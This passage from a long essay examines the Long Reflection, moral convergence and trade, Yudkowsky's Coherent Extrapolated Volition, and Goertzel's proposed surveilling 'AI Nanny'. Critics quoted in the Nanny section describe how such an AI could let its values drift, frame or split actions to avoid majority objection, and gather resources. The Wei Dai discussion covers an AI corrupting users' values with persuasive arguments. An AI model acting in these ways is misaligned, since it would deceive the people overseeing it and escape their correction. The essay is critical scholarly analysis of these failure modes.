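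The essay's objections to MacAskill's specific safeguards are stronger. He wants to use migration to judge which societies are good to live in. But a slightly happier country with almost no children could draw its people from a country that raised them, and would look like the better society even though it could not survive alone. His population limits, meant to keep any culture from being able to conquer the rest, would also interfere. The United States and its closest allies may already be strong enough to worry a planner, so they might have to stop admitting people, and migration would then no longer measure how attractive they were. If people expected a country to reach its limit soon, they might rush to get in first, like depositors in a bank run.

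A commenter on the essay argued that many people devote themselves to a moral cause because something terrible is happening and they feel they must stop it. In a world that had already dealt with its emergencies, people might form quite different values. The commenter concluded that reflection under such conditions isn't neutral, but did not say whether the effect would be better or worse.

The author concludes that reflection should happen alongside economic growth and the settlement of space. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* also allows for this, describing a reflection that may take place before humanity moves forward, while it does so, or both, and that draws on real-world experiments as well as theory. Allowing economic growth during the reflection seems a sensible amendment that Ord could accept, but allowing space settlement gives up the main thing the pause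 was supposed to protect.

Even growth on Earth has limits, and whether the reflection would reach them again depends on its length. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year becomes about 380 times larger in three centuries. That is hard to imagine but perhaps not absurd, since much of the growth could come from better ideas and services. After ten thousand years the economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A civilisation that stayed at home for that long could not keep growing at anything like modern rates, even if nobody forbade it, and would then face the contest over fixed resources that the essay describes.

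### Getting out again

Even if rivalry were overcome, Hanson sees a real possibility that the Long Reflection would never end. If a world government prevented large changes for centuries, allowing only those that served the discussion, people would grow up in a static world and get used to it. Many would come to think it proper, or even ideal. Since ending the period is supposed to require a strong consensus, a small group could then veto every proposal to end it.

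Stocker suggests that the philosophers might not help. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, philosophers in a Long Reflection might defend the arrangements their own society depended on, including whatever people had done to bring the Reflection about. He also asks why anyone enjoying a ten-thousand-year philosophy project would want to stop. The Forum's point that humans adapt easily to static societies is as much a reason to expect trouble ending the pause as to think it could last.

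Proponents had good reason to want a high threshold for irreversible action, since it protects everyone from a temporary majority with a bad idea. But the same threshold gives a minority a veto. If nine-tenths of humanity must agree, slightly more than a tenth can keep the rest waiting indefinitely, whether that minority is wise or merely comfortable with things as they are.

Ord's standard for success is demanding too. When Wiblin and colleagues asked him whether the reflection would end up looking like ordinary tribal politics, he agreed that present political debate falls far short of what he has in mind. He said political fights tend to stop at a point that reflects who happens to be powerful rather than at a lasting consensus. He named market competition and intractable disagreement as possible obstacles, but said the point is "not to achieve the impossible". He takes some comfort in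 how calm discussion of ideal futures is at the moment, though he expects that people may fight fiercely once they realise they could put their answers into practice. If he is right, the fighting would come when humanity had to decide whether to end the reflection.

Ord's version partly remedies this by letting humanity decide different questions at different times, so that no single vote has to end the Long Reflection. A minority could still block the settlement of other galaxies, but doing so would not prevent people from changing their form of government. This remaining veto matters because proponents themselves think most of the future's value lies in those galaxies. A fixed end date, like the one Goertzel sets for the AI Nanny, would shift the advantage away from the minority, which could no longer prolong the pause by refusing to agree. However, the date might arrive before people had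 learned what they needed to know.

### How much danger of a stall is worth accepting

On the Forum, one defender of the Long Reflection accepted that it might never end but said it would still be better than the alternatives, including an AGI that destroyed humanity and an economy of emulated human minds in which competition gradually removed everything people care about. Someone else objected that Ord places the reflection after such dangers have passed, so preventing them can't count as one of its benefits. A third commenter thought the dispute was entirely about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated minds that contains little of what most people cherish, and the commenter's reading was that Hanson dislikes the Long Reflection because he does not particularly want the future to be good by present human standards.

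Hanson answered that he does have values and that the world of *The Age of Em* contains a great deal of what he values, probably more than today's world does. He ranked even an unregulated version of it above a reflection that never ended, and he doubted that any constraints people chose after a long reflection would improve it. This disagreement about values affects how bad one thinks a permanent stall would be, but it has no bearing on whether a stall is likely. Someone who found the world of the book horrifying could still agree with everything Hanson says about vetoes.

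Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity acts without a Long Reflection, 1.1 if it completes one, and nothing if the reflection stalls permanently. If the chance of a stall is *p*, the expected value of reflecting is 1.1 × (1 − *p*), which is greater than 1 only if *p* is below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 per cent.

More generally, if reflection adds a fraction *g* and a stalled world is worth *s*, the highest acceptable chance of a stall is *g* / (1 + *g* − *s*), provided *s* is less than 1.

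| Value of a stalled world | Reflection adds 10% | Reflection adds 50% | Reflection doubles the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| Half of the future without reflection | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| Nine-tenths of it | 50% | 83% | 91% |

MacAskill believes that the best future would be astronomically better than a merely excellent one, so he could hope for gains well beyond those in the table and accept a considerable risk of getting stuck. The Forum's defender thinks a stalled world would be better than what humanity would otherwise get, which puts *s* above 1 and makes reflection the better choice even if it is certain never to end. Anyone who expects a modest improvement, and thinks ten billion people on one planet are a tiny part of what the future could contain, can accept much less risk of getting stuck.

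A delay of ten thousand years out of a billion lowers the 9 per cent threshold by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so the chances of getting stuck and of a catastrophe matter far more than the lost time. Proponents are right that waiting loses little if the future is long, but a long future also makes a permanent stall worse. The loss is the same whether people cannot end the Long Reflection or merely never do, although Ord would call only the first an existential catastrophe.

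If the risk of getting stuck is the same in every century, a total limit of 9 per cent allows about 1.9 per cent a century over five hundred years, but less than 0.1 per cent a century over ten thousand. Hanson's argument implies that the risk would instead grow over time as people forgot any other way of living. Another century of reflection is worthwhile only if it improves humanity's eventual choice by enough to outweigh the added risk of getting stuck. The most useful arguments and experiments would probably come fairly early, so the best length for a reflection is likely to be far shorter than a comparison with billions of years suggests.

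## Would reflection reach an answer, and could an AI do the reflecting?

The calculation of how much risk of a stall to accept was based on the assumption that a completed reflection would improve the future. That assumption depends on three claims: that there is a correct answer about what is valuable, that reflection would lead people to it, and that they would then act on it.

If there is no correct answer, people could debate for ten thousand years without finding one, though they might get clearer about what they themselves want. If there is an answer but reflection leads people to a wrong one, humanity takes on all the risks of the pause and ends up more confident in a mistake. And if people find the answer but don't care about it, they will understand morality better, but the future will be much the same as it would have been without the reflection.

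Suppose a reflection doubles the value of the future if all three claims are true and adds nothing otherwise. If each claim has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the expected gain is one-eighth of the future's value without a reflection. If a stalled world is worth nothing, the highest acceptable chance of a stall is then about 11 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if all three claims were certain.

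### Is there an answer to find?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) often writes as if there were objective facts about value, but he thinks his argument works without them. Someone who rejects such facts can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. This substitution keeps the idea of a correct answer, but that answer may differ from person to person. It also assumes that only one process counts as "ideal reflection".

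The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that reflection would reach an answer. His *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the theory that something is valuable for you because an ideal version of you would value it. This ideal version is commonly said to have full information. No human brain could hold it all, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and it can't explain why in terms he would understand. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or its values may have become alien to his. He can't settle this by checking which of them is right about value, because under the theory the ideal self's verdict determines what is valuable for him.

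The order in which people learn things could matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist's answer will depend on whether they count reading it as part of ideal reflection or as brainwashing. Their present preferences about how to reflect may not settle this, since those preferences may conflict or be mistaken. Asking what they would prefer after ideal reflection is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

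Carlsmith still thinks reflection is useful. Hardly any plausible ideal version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks, so he can safely rule that out. Where the versions disagree, he thinks people have to choose what to value and can't settle the question by further inquiry. A Long Reflection could therefore rule out many bad futures without finding a best one, and whoever decided which arguments people heard first might influence which of the remaining futures they chose.

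Stocker reaches a similar conclusion by way of Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, who held that genuine goods can conflict. Classical and Christian ethics both contain values worth having, but Stocker says that in two thousand years nobody has built a state on the classical ideal without systematically breaking Christian rules. Even within the classical world, Athens offered broad political participation, while Sparta had kings and compulsory military service. If goods exclude one another, there are several worthwhile ways to organise society and no best one. Stocker regards the Golden Rule, which people might all accept, as a rule for five-year-olds that is far too simple to guide a civilisation.

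Greek city-states were small and poor, so their failure to combine these goods is limited evidence about what a much richer civilisation could do. Such a civilisation could have an Athens and a Sparta on different continents, or around different stars. This would satisfy people who want their own way of life to exist somewhere, but not people who want it to exist everywhere. Berlin's view also allows that some societies are simply bad. It gives reason to doubt that a reflection would end in a single plan, but much less reason to think the reflection would achieve nothing.

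### Would people agree, and would they care?

MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse take up these questions in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume, based on a companion essay, that only a narrow range of futures would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. They ask whether people would aim for that range under reasonably good conditions.

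MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most hopeful possibility "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good, and this would significantly motivate them. They must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, and would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more, does not have this motivation. If this kind of convergence were likely, even a world dictator might reflect and then choose well. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought so, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely.

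People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them and must decide what to use them for. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

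Moral progress so far is limited evidence too. People judge the past by values they inherited from it, so history will tend to look like progress whichever way it went. Real progress often came about because mistreated people protested and organised. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest or organise. Digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude wouldn't do so either.

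Advanced AI could help people reflect by resolving factual disputes and correcting errors of logic. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But if there are no objective moral facts, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences are too vague to settle this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

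If there are objective moral facts, agreement is more likely, but the truth might strike most people as bizarre. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and do nothing about it, like people who accept that they ought to give to charity but don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an argument might persuade someone who had millions of years to think about it, but not persuade the same person now. They imagine explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. A Long Reflection would give people time to follow such arguments, but the extra time would not give them a motive to act on the conclusions.

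Great wealth might make people more generous. A person soon has enough houses, but there is nearly always someone else to help, so even someone with a weak preference for helping others could spend most of a vast fortune on them. The giving of present-day billionaires offers little support for this. They own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. The very rich might also have selfish desires that are never satisfied, such as for more years of bliss or more galaxies than a rival has.

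Much of this pessimism, like much of the case for a very long reflection, depends on how few futures would be nearly as good as the best one. If a merely excellent future would be nearly as good, agreement on health, freedom and avoiding cruelty might be enough.

### Trade instead of agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse have more hope for trade. They think that even if only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, find the right view and want to act on it, those few might still get most of what they want, just as a collector of coins showing Julius Caesar could buy most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth. People with ordinary ideas of a good life could take the Milky Way, and a small group of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Groups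 that value happiness and groups that value wisdom could also share resources by creating beings that were both very happy and very wise. Superintelligent negotiators could find such bargains and write contracts that nobody could break.

Trade works less well between groups that always want more resources and want them for incompatible purposes. Two sects that both value worship but have different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The starting share of people with the right view then matters a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruistic aims will be about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing with their resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand has such aims overall, about one in a hundred of that group would, and these altruists might end up with only a small fraction of the universe.

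Threats could do more damage. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used for good. Either way, he may think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that how promising trade is depends on which view is correct and on whether anyone carries out such threats.

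| How value works on the correct view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody can make them |
|---|---|---|
| Value levels off as resources grow, and goods can make up for bads | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| Value levels off, but bads count far more than goods | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| Value levels off, with separate totals for goods and bads | Unlikely, and the future may be bad overall | Much more hopeful |
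| Value keeps rising with resources | Uncertain, and unlikely if bads count heavily | Still doubtful |

They admit that they have not studied threats closely, and little public research exists, partly because writing about the subject could make threats more common.

Two other conditions could prevent good trades altogether. If only a few people hold power, it might be that none of them holds the right view. A majority could also ban something that it doesn't care about but a minority values enormously. In either case, the collector's strategy fails because nobody is able or allowed to sell.

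Because people could trade, a Long Reflection would not have to end in consensus, which fits Ord's fallback of seeking the best compromise between views that won't converge. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many people today would be satisfied with a comfortable life and might leave distant galaxies to anyone who wanted them. Once they are immensely rich, they may want more of everything and be harder to satisfy. Waiting for wisdom could therefore make compromise harder, unless people agree on the outlines early and leave the details open.

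These arguments have made MacAskill more optimistic overall. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now says 5 to 10 per cent.

### Handing the reflection to a machine

Whether an AI could do the reflecting depends partly on why minds would agree. If sound arguments lead any careful thinker towards the same view, an AI should get there too, and faster. If humans would agree only because they start out alike, an AI with a different starting point might reach a different view. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this second possibility less plausible than many people do, because they doubt that humans' similarity is enough to make them agree.

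The planet-sized computer might finish the reflection in days, but only if moral philosophy is a kind of computation. Stocker thinks pure mathematics probably is, but is less sure about philosophy. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to be a possession for all time, yet he could only have written it in a particular place, under particular pressures. If such circumstances give great works their strengths as well as their weaknesses, a machine thinking in isolation might produce work with neither. Stocker also worries that training such a machine could mean creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, which would give people a strong motive to decide that those minds had never mattered.

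The best-known design for delegating the reflection to an AI is older than the Long Reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposes an AI that works out everybody's "volition", meaning what they would choose if they knew the facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

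The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also predict how they would influence one another as they grew wiser together. It would track how uncertain each prediction was, how far a person's wishes contradicted one another, and how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. Then it would look for wishes that agree, weighing them by strength and clarity as well as by numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

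The AI would act where wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. Yudkowsky wanted it to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the project should fail visibly and safely. He also meant the procedure only as a starting point, which could be replaced entirely if that was what humanity was predicted to want. Within two days of writing the essay, he no longer thought his rules about levels of agreement necessarily belonged in the first version.

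In a Long Reflection, people would change their own minds and could explain why. Yudkowsky's AI would instead predict how their minds would change and act on their behalf before they did. MacAskill wants machines to offer arguments and humans to judge them, but Yudkowsky thought the AI should probably not argue with humanity or even show its reasoning, so that people would keep inventing their own philosophies. He hoped it would give emergency first aid and a "breathing space to grow up", and let people vote directly once they were wise enough. A prediction could be ready long before any rival broke the pause, and hundreds of generations would not have to stay committed to it. But people would have to accept the results without following the reasoning.

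Yudkowsky acknowledged that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to be kind after extrapolation, and that the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He refused to forbid this in advance, because programmers who wrote in their own list of rights would be taking over the world and would probably get some of the rights wrong. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could say only yes or no. But a judge today would have trouble telling moral progress from disaster, just as an American from 1800 shown the year 2000 would have been horrified by much that was good about it, including the acceptance of interracial marriage.

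Someone also has to decide how far to extrapolate. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. If learning more would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, it is hard to see why he should regard the computer scientist's wishes as his own. Carlsmith's circularity also applies here, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might settle on different results, and did not mind as long as each was a good place to live. That is reasonable if many futures are nearly as good as the best, but if few are, the programmers' choice of starting definition could lose most of the value.

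### Sound arguments and persuasive ones

Wei Dai thinks that a good future depends on answering philosophical questions that humans find very hard. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, his 2019 post, lists five ways that a world with advanced AI might manage it:

1. People solve the important problems beforehand and program in the answers.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build an AI that can do it.
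3. The AI learns to reason from humans, or runs simulations of them.
4. Everyone stops technological progress after AI arrives and holds a Long Reflection.
5. AIs obey their users, and enough users care about philosophy to keep the questions open until somebody answers them.

Yudkowsky's design belongs mostly under the third, and MacAskill's version of the Long Reflection combines the last two. Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and the weaknesses of human minds make all five hard.

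Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was most hopeful about obedient AI. Dai (2019), in the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, replied that such an AI could corrupt the values of the people it serves, either by accident or because someone used it to do so deliberately. In a fast-changing world, an AI would have to ask its user about many unfamiliar matters, and the questions might change what the user cares about. A cautious company could have its AI avoid these questions, but it might then lose customers to a less cautious one.

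Shah answered that people can have corrupting thoughts without AI, and that a careful system could hold back risky questions until it and its user had worked out which ones were safe. Dai replied that they would have to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which is itself an unsolved philosophical problem. He doubted that AI would help much with it if humans had made little progress by the time AI reached their level. Shah suspected the opposite, because he thought humans are only just capable of philosophy, so machines might have more room to improve on them there than in technology.

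This is a serious problem for the Long Reflection as well. Ord hopes for a consensus that people would still accept a thousand years later. If everyone spent those thousand years talking to the same persuasive machine, they might well keep accepting its conclusions whether or not they were true. Stopping all philosophical argument would protect people from bad arguments but would also end the reflection.

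Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so they don't have to trust the proof's author or find its style convincing. Moral philosophy has no comparable way to check its conclusions. A computer could confirm that a conclusion about population ethics follows from its premises, but philosophers mostly disagree about the premises.

In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai adds that commercial incentives could leave AI with a wider gap between technical and philosophical ability than humans have. If customers pay more for technical ability, developers may spend more on improving it. People might also struggle to notice the gap. An episode of Forethought's interview podcast discusses whether anyone could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than any human, since they would be judging work beyond their own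 competence.

The speakers also discuss a possible check, which is to give AIs different standards of reasoning and look for conclusions they share. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the AIs had also learned from different material, since AIs with the same training might share its mistakes. The same episode covers the danger that developers who discard moral conclusions they find weird may be left with something mediocre. An AI trained that way in Aristotle's Athens would probably have learned to defend slavery.

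## The AI Nanny: design and argument

The AI Nanny would keep people safe while they worked out what humanity ultimately wants, or did something else. Yudkowsky's machine would have to work that out itself. Goertzel chose the smaller task because he thought engineers could manage it within a couple of decades, given an effort like the Manhattan Project. He calls his essay a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, and says the idea of an AI Nanny irritates him.

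### The options he turned down

Goertzel came to the idea after finding fault with other futurists' proposals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained relinquishment", in which society gives up selected dangerous lines of research and continues the rest. Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce this, because regulators are too slow to keep up with technology. The writer Bill McKibben and the computer scientist Bill Joy would give up far more. Goertzel objected that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. Yudkowsky hoped for a superintelligence that kept humane goals while rewriting itself, which Goertzel thought would take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected machines to make humanity obsolete and encouraged people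 to see this as desirable.

The Nanny is closest to Kurzweil's option. Technology would keep advancing under it, and the machine would block only the dangerous parts. Goertzel calls this continued advance a "Surge", a word he borrows from the futurist Max More. The Nanny is not meant to produce the static world that Hanson fears from a Long Reflection.

### The machine

Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly superhuman" and compares its lead over humans to the gap between humans and apes. Few people would call that gap mild, since apes cannot follow what humans plan, let alone check it. The word makes more sense on the scale that the philosopher David Chalmers uses in *The Singularity* when replying to Goertzel and other commentators. Chalmers's top grade is for machines as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse, and he puts the Nanny in the grade below.

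The design depends on the Nanny being much more intelligent than humans. When critics ask how it would notice somebody building a machine smarter than itself, Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. But other parts of the design rely on humans to tell the Nanny when it has misunderstood its job, which chimps couldn't do for their supervisor. A smaller gap in intelligence would make it easier for people to check the Nanny, but also to hide things from it.

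The Nanny would watch the whole world, online and offline. To show that this is feasible, Goertzel cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. Brin describes people watching one another, whereas the Nanny would be a single machine watching everyone. It would act through a huge number of robots and through connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run homes and buildings. If someone started making a dangerous virus, the Nanny might lock the laboratory, stop the delivery van and send robots to clear the benches, all without human help.

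The AI Nanny would also have an explicit set of goals and would take the actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel was working on such designs, including his OpenCog project. He admits that turning an AI into a nanny might be harder if its builders had copied the human brain without understanding how the brain represents things. The same worry applies to the large neural networks behind today's most capable AI, which get their aims from training rather than from a written list.

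### Seven built-in goals

In shortened form, Goertzel's list tells the machine to:

1. leave its preprogrammed goals unchanged;
2. avoid changing its own general intelligence rapidly;
3. cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
4. help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
5. prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals;
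6. avoid actions with results that a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about the actions in advance;
7. stay open to suggestions from intelligent, thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

He does not rank these goals, and some of them conflict, most seriously over the handover.

The rule against changing goals is meant to stop the Nanny from becoming a tyrant, though Goertzel thinks it would have no reason to become one anyway. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals would not automatically become greedy. But its goals could change in effect while their wording stayed the same. Althaus (2011) shared the essay on LessWrong in *LINK*, and a reader posting as jimrandomh pointed out that an AI's values can drift as the world changes and as the definitions it uses to interpret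 the world change with it. Suppose some people copy their minds onto computers in the Nanny's first century. The Nanny would then have to decide whether the copies count towards "a strong majority of humans", without an answer in its original goals.

Limiting the Nanny's intelligence should keep it close to the machine its designers tested. Jimrandomh thought such a limit was probably a good safeguard, but only for a short time during development and testing. A lot depends on what counts as growing "rapidly". If intelligence could be measured on a single scale, growth of 2 per cent a year would hardly seem rapid, but over 200 years it would make the Nanny about 52 times as intelligent.

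The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI will tend to acquire resources, protect itself and improve itself, which would give the Nanny reasons to grow regardless of what its designers wanted. Goertzel answers that the argument is mainly about evolution, so it applies to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. This seems to overlook the economic reasoning in Omohundro's argument, which *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises as the idea that extra resources are useful for nearly any goal. A machine without rivals would still find more factories useful if its task was to abolish scarcity. But Omohundro's argument also helps Goertzel, because it implies that an AI will tend to protect the goals it already has.

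The mandate to abolish disease, death and scarcity makes the wait much easier to accept. It also removes the reason Bostrom saw for people to hurry if they care only about those already alive. Goertzel uses this to answer the complaint that people might learn to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. He says nobody would be dying during the wait and people would be having a pretty good time.

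Goertzel worded the ban on technologies to protect the Nanny's ability to do its job, so it covers more than a list of weapons would. It would clearly cover an engineered plague, which would undo the Nanny's work against disease. It might also cover strong encryption, which would let people make plans the Nanny could not see.

The rule about majorities is the main protection for people living under the Nanny, and jimrandomh found several ways it could fail. Whether people object to an action depends partly on how it is presented, and the Nanny could choose the presentation. It could also divide an objectionable action into innocent-looking steps. Some actions might be too complicated for people to understand, or people might come to trust the Nanny so much that they objected to nothing. Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would not protect a minority from something that most people were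 happy with.

Goertzel includes the instruction to keep an open mind because nobody can state goals precisely. He calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution, and accepts that the Nanny might misread this instruction too and become closed-minded about all the others. Jimrandomh worried about the opposite danger, that if people can correct the machine's interpretation of its goals, they can also talk it into a wrong one. He thought it might be safer to let only a few exceptionally good thinkers make suggestions, provided they kept their sanity and their values as they grew very old.

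### The five premises

Goertzel rests his case on four empirical claims and a value judgement:

1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will increasingly lack the ability to monitor technology around the world and to prevent extremely dangerous events.
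4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

He concludes that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea. The first premise must mean that halting technology is impracticable with today's institutions, because a working Nanny would itself halt some of it.

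Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defend this premise for AGI. They imagine a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it obvious to governments and the public that useful human-level AI is coming. They argue that after such a moment, some countries would continue development whatever the others agreed, and cheating would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. Before that moment, no government would want to give up the benefits of ordinary AI, and nobody could say exactly which systems to ban. A workshop of about a dozen experts had tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusions. An AI Nanny would face the same difficulty, since it too would have to decide which programs counted as steps towards a forbidden one.

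A ban might be more practical if it applied to hardware. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, counted about 200 computer chip factories worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. Closing them could slow AI drastically, although enough chips to build an AGI might already exist. They also consider a United Nations agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. To be effective, it would need the power to use force, which they think would make it equivalent to a world government for AI. If they are right, Goertzel's premise is too strong, but the alternative to a Nanny would require almost as much political agreement as the Nanny would.

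The fifth premise rules out a Nanny that lasts forever, so the permanent version mentioned in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* would need a different argument. Goertzel does not say how long "very long" is. He evidently thinks 200 years is short enough, but MacAskill's ten thousand years might be too long.

### Easy destruction and the vulnerable world

Bostrom developed the worry that destruction keeps getting easier in 2019, as the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. His statement of it, quoted in Hanson's post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly gets destroyed unless it leaves its present condition, in which it has little capacity for preventive policing or global governance. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object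 and a battery. Governments might then have tried to ban physics, or to remove all the glass or metal. In reality a nuclear bomb needs materials that are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that reproduces part of Bostrom's conclusion, includes his comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can draw a black ball, an invention that devastates civilisation, but can't put it back. Bostrom also considers inventions that give powerful states, or large numbers of ordinary people, an incentive to do something ruinous. His hypothesis is therefore broader than Goertzel's second premise, which concerns only the growing power of individuals and groups to do damage.

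*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another forum post, replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that it isn't clear technology must keep advancing. Goertzel has made a similar point himself. He and Pitt note that plenty of information about dangerous technologies is already public, but terrorist groups make little use of it. They suggest that the people who join such groups usually can't turn published science into working devices.

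Few people would destroy civilisation if they could, but this protects everyone else only if the means also stay rare, or if skilled people remain much less likely to want a catastrophe. The means are rare while destruction takes skill. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation, and that such people are as likely as anyone else to have the means. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one would use them is 0.1 per cent. With a million people it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is over 99.99 per cent. Nobody knows whether any technology will ever give millions of people such power.

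If one did, the police would have to be almost perfect. With ten attempts a year over the Nanny's 200-year term, they would need a miss rate of no more than about one in 19,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, and no human police force comes near that rate for any crime.

According to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Bostrom suggested in an interview with the head of the TED conferences that everyone wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras pointing in several directions, and that AI monitor the data in "freedom centers". He told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he sees it as identifying what a general ability to stabilise civilisation would require. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes a passage in which Bostrom calls the protection a considerable reason in favour of surveillance and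 global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis. The commenter says Bostrom goes on to discuss the drawbacks.

Bostrom's argument therefore supports preventive policing but doesn't show that one AI should run it. To show that, Goertzel needs his third premise, that humans will become less and less able to monitor technology themselves. His evidence that a Nanny is feasible also counts against this premise, because he says surveillance technology is advancing very fast, and human agencies could use the same cameras and sensors. He could answer that agencies would have too much data to process or would react too slowly. That is plausible, but it may show only that they need good software, not that the software should govern.

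### Would a Nanny be easier to build?

The fourth premise has drawn the most criticism. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied AGI safety, argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems as building a fully friendly AI. The encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* records this objection, and Turchin and colleagues repeat it.

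Several commenters on Althaus's post had already given reasons for thinking so. One argued that anyone who can reliably program goals into a machine smarter than humans must already know how to state human values in full, since aiming at anything less would be insanely dangerous. Vladimir Nesov thought a Nanny might be even harder to build than a friendly AI, because its designers would face the usual dangers and also have to make it carry out one specific wish. Jimrandomh agreed that a machine with full control of the world poses most of the same safety problems even if its intelligence is capped.

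Goertzel finds it "wholly implausible" that a Nanny would be the harder machine to build. He thinks the worst difficulty is preserving a machine's goals while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and the Nanny would not rewrite itself in that way. He also thinks nobody can remove the uncertainty about how anything massively more intelligent than its makers would behave. By comparison, he says, a Nanny is "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can ever guarantee friendliness in a vastly superhuman machine, so they look for ways to improve the odds.

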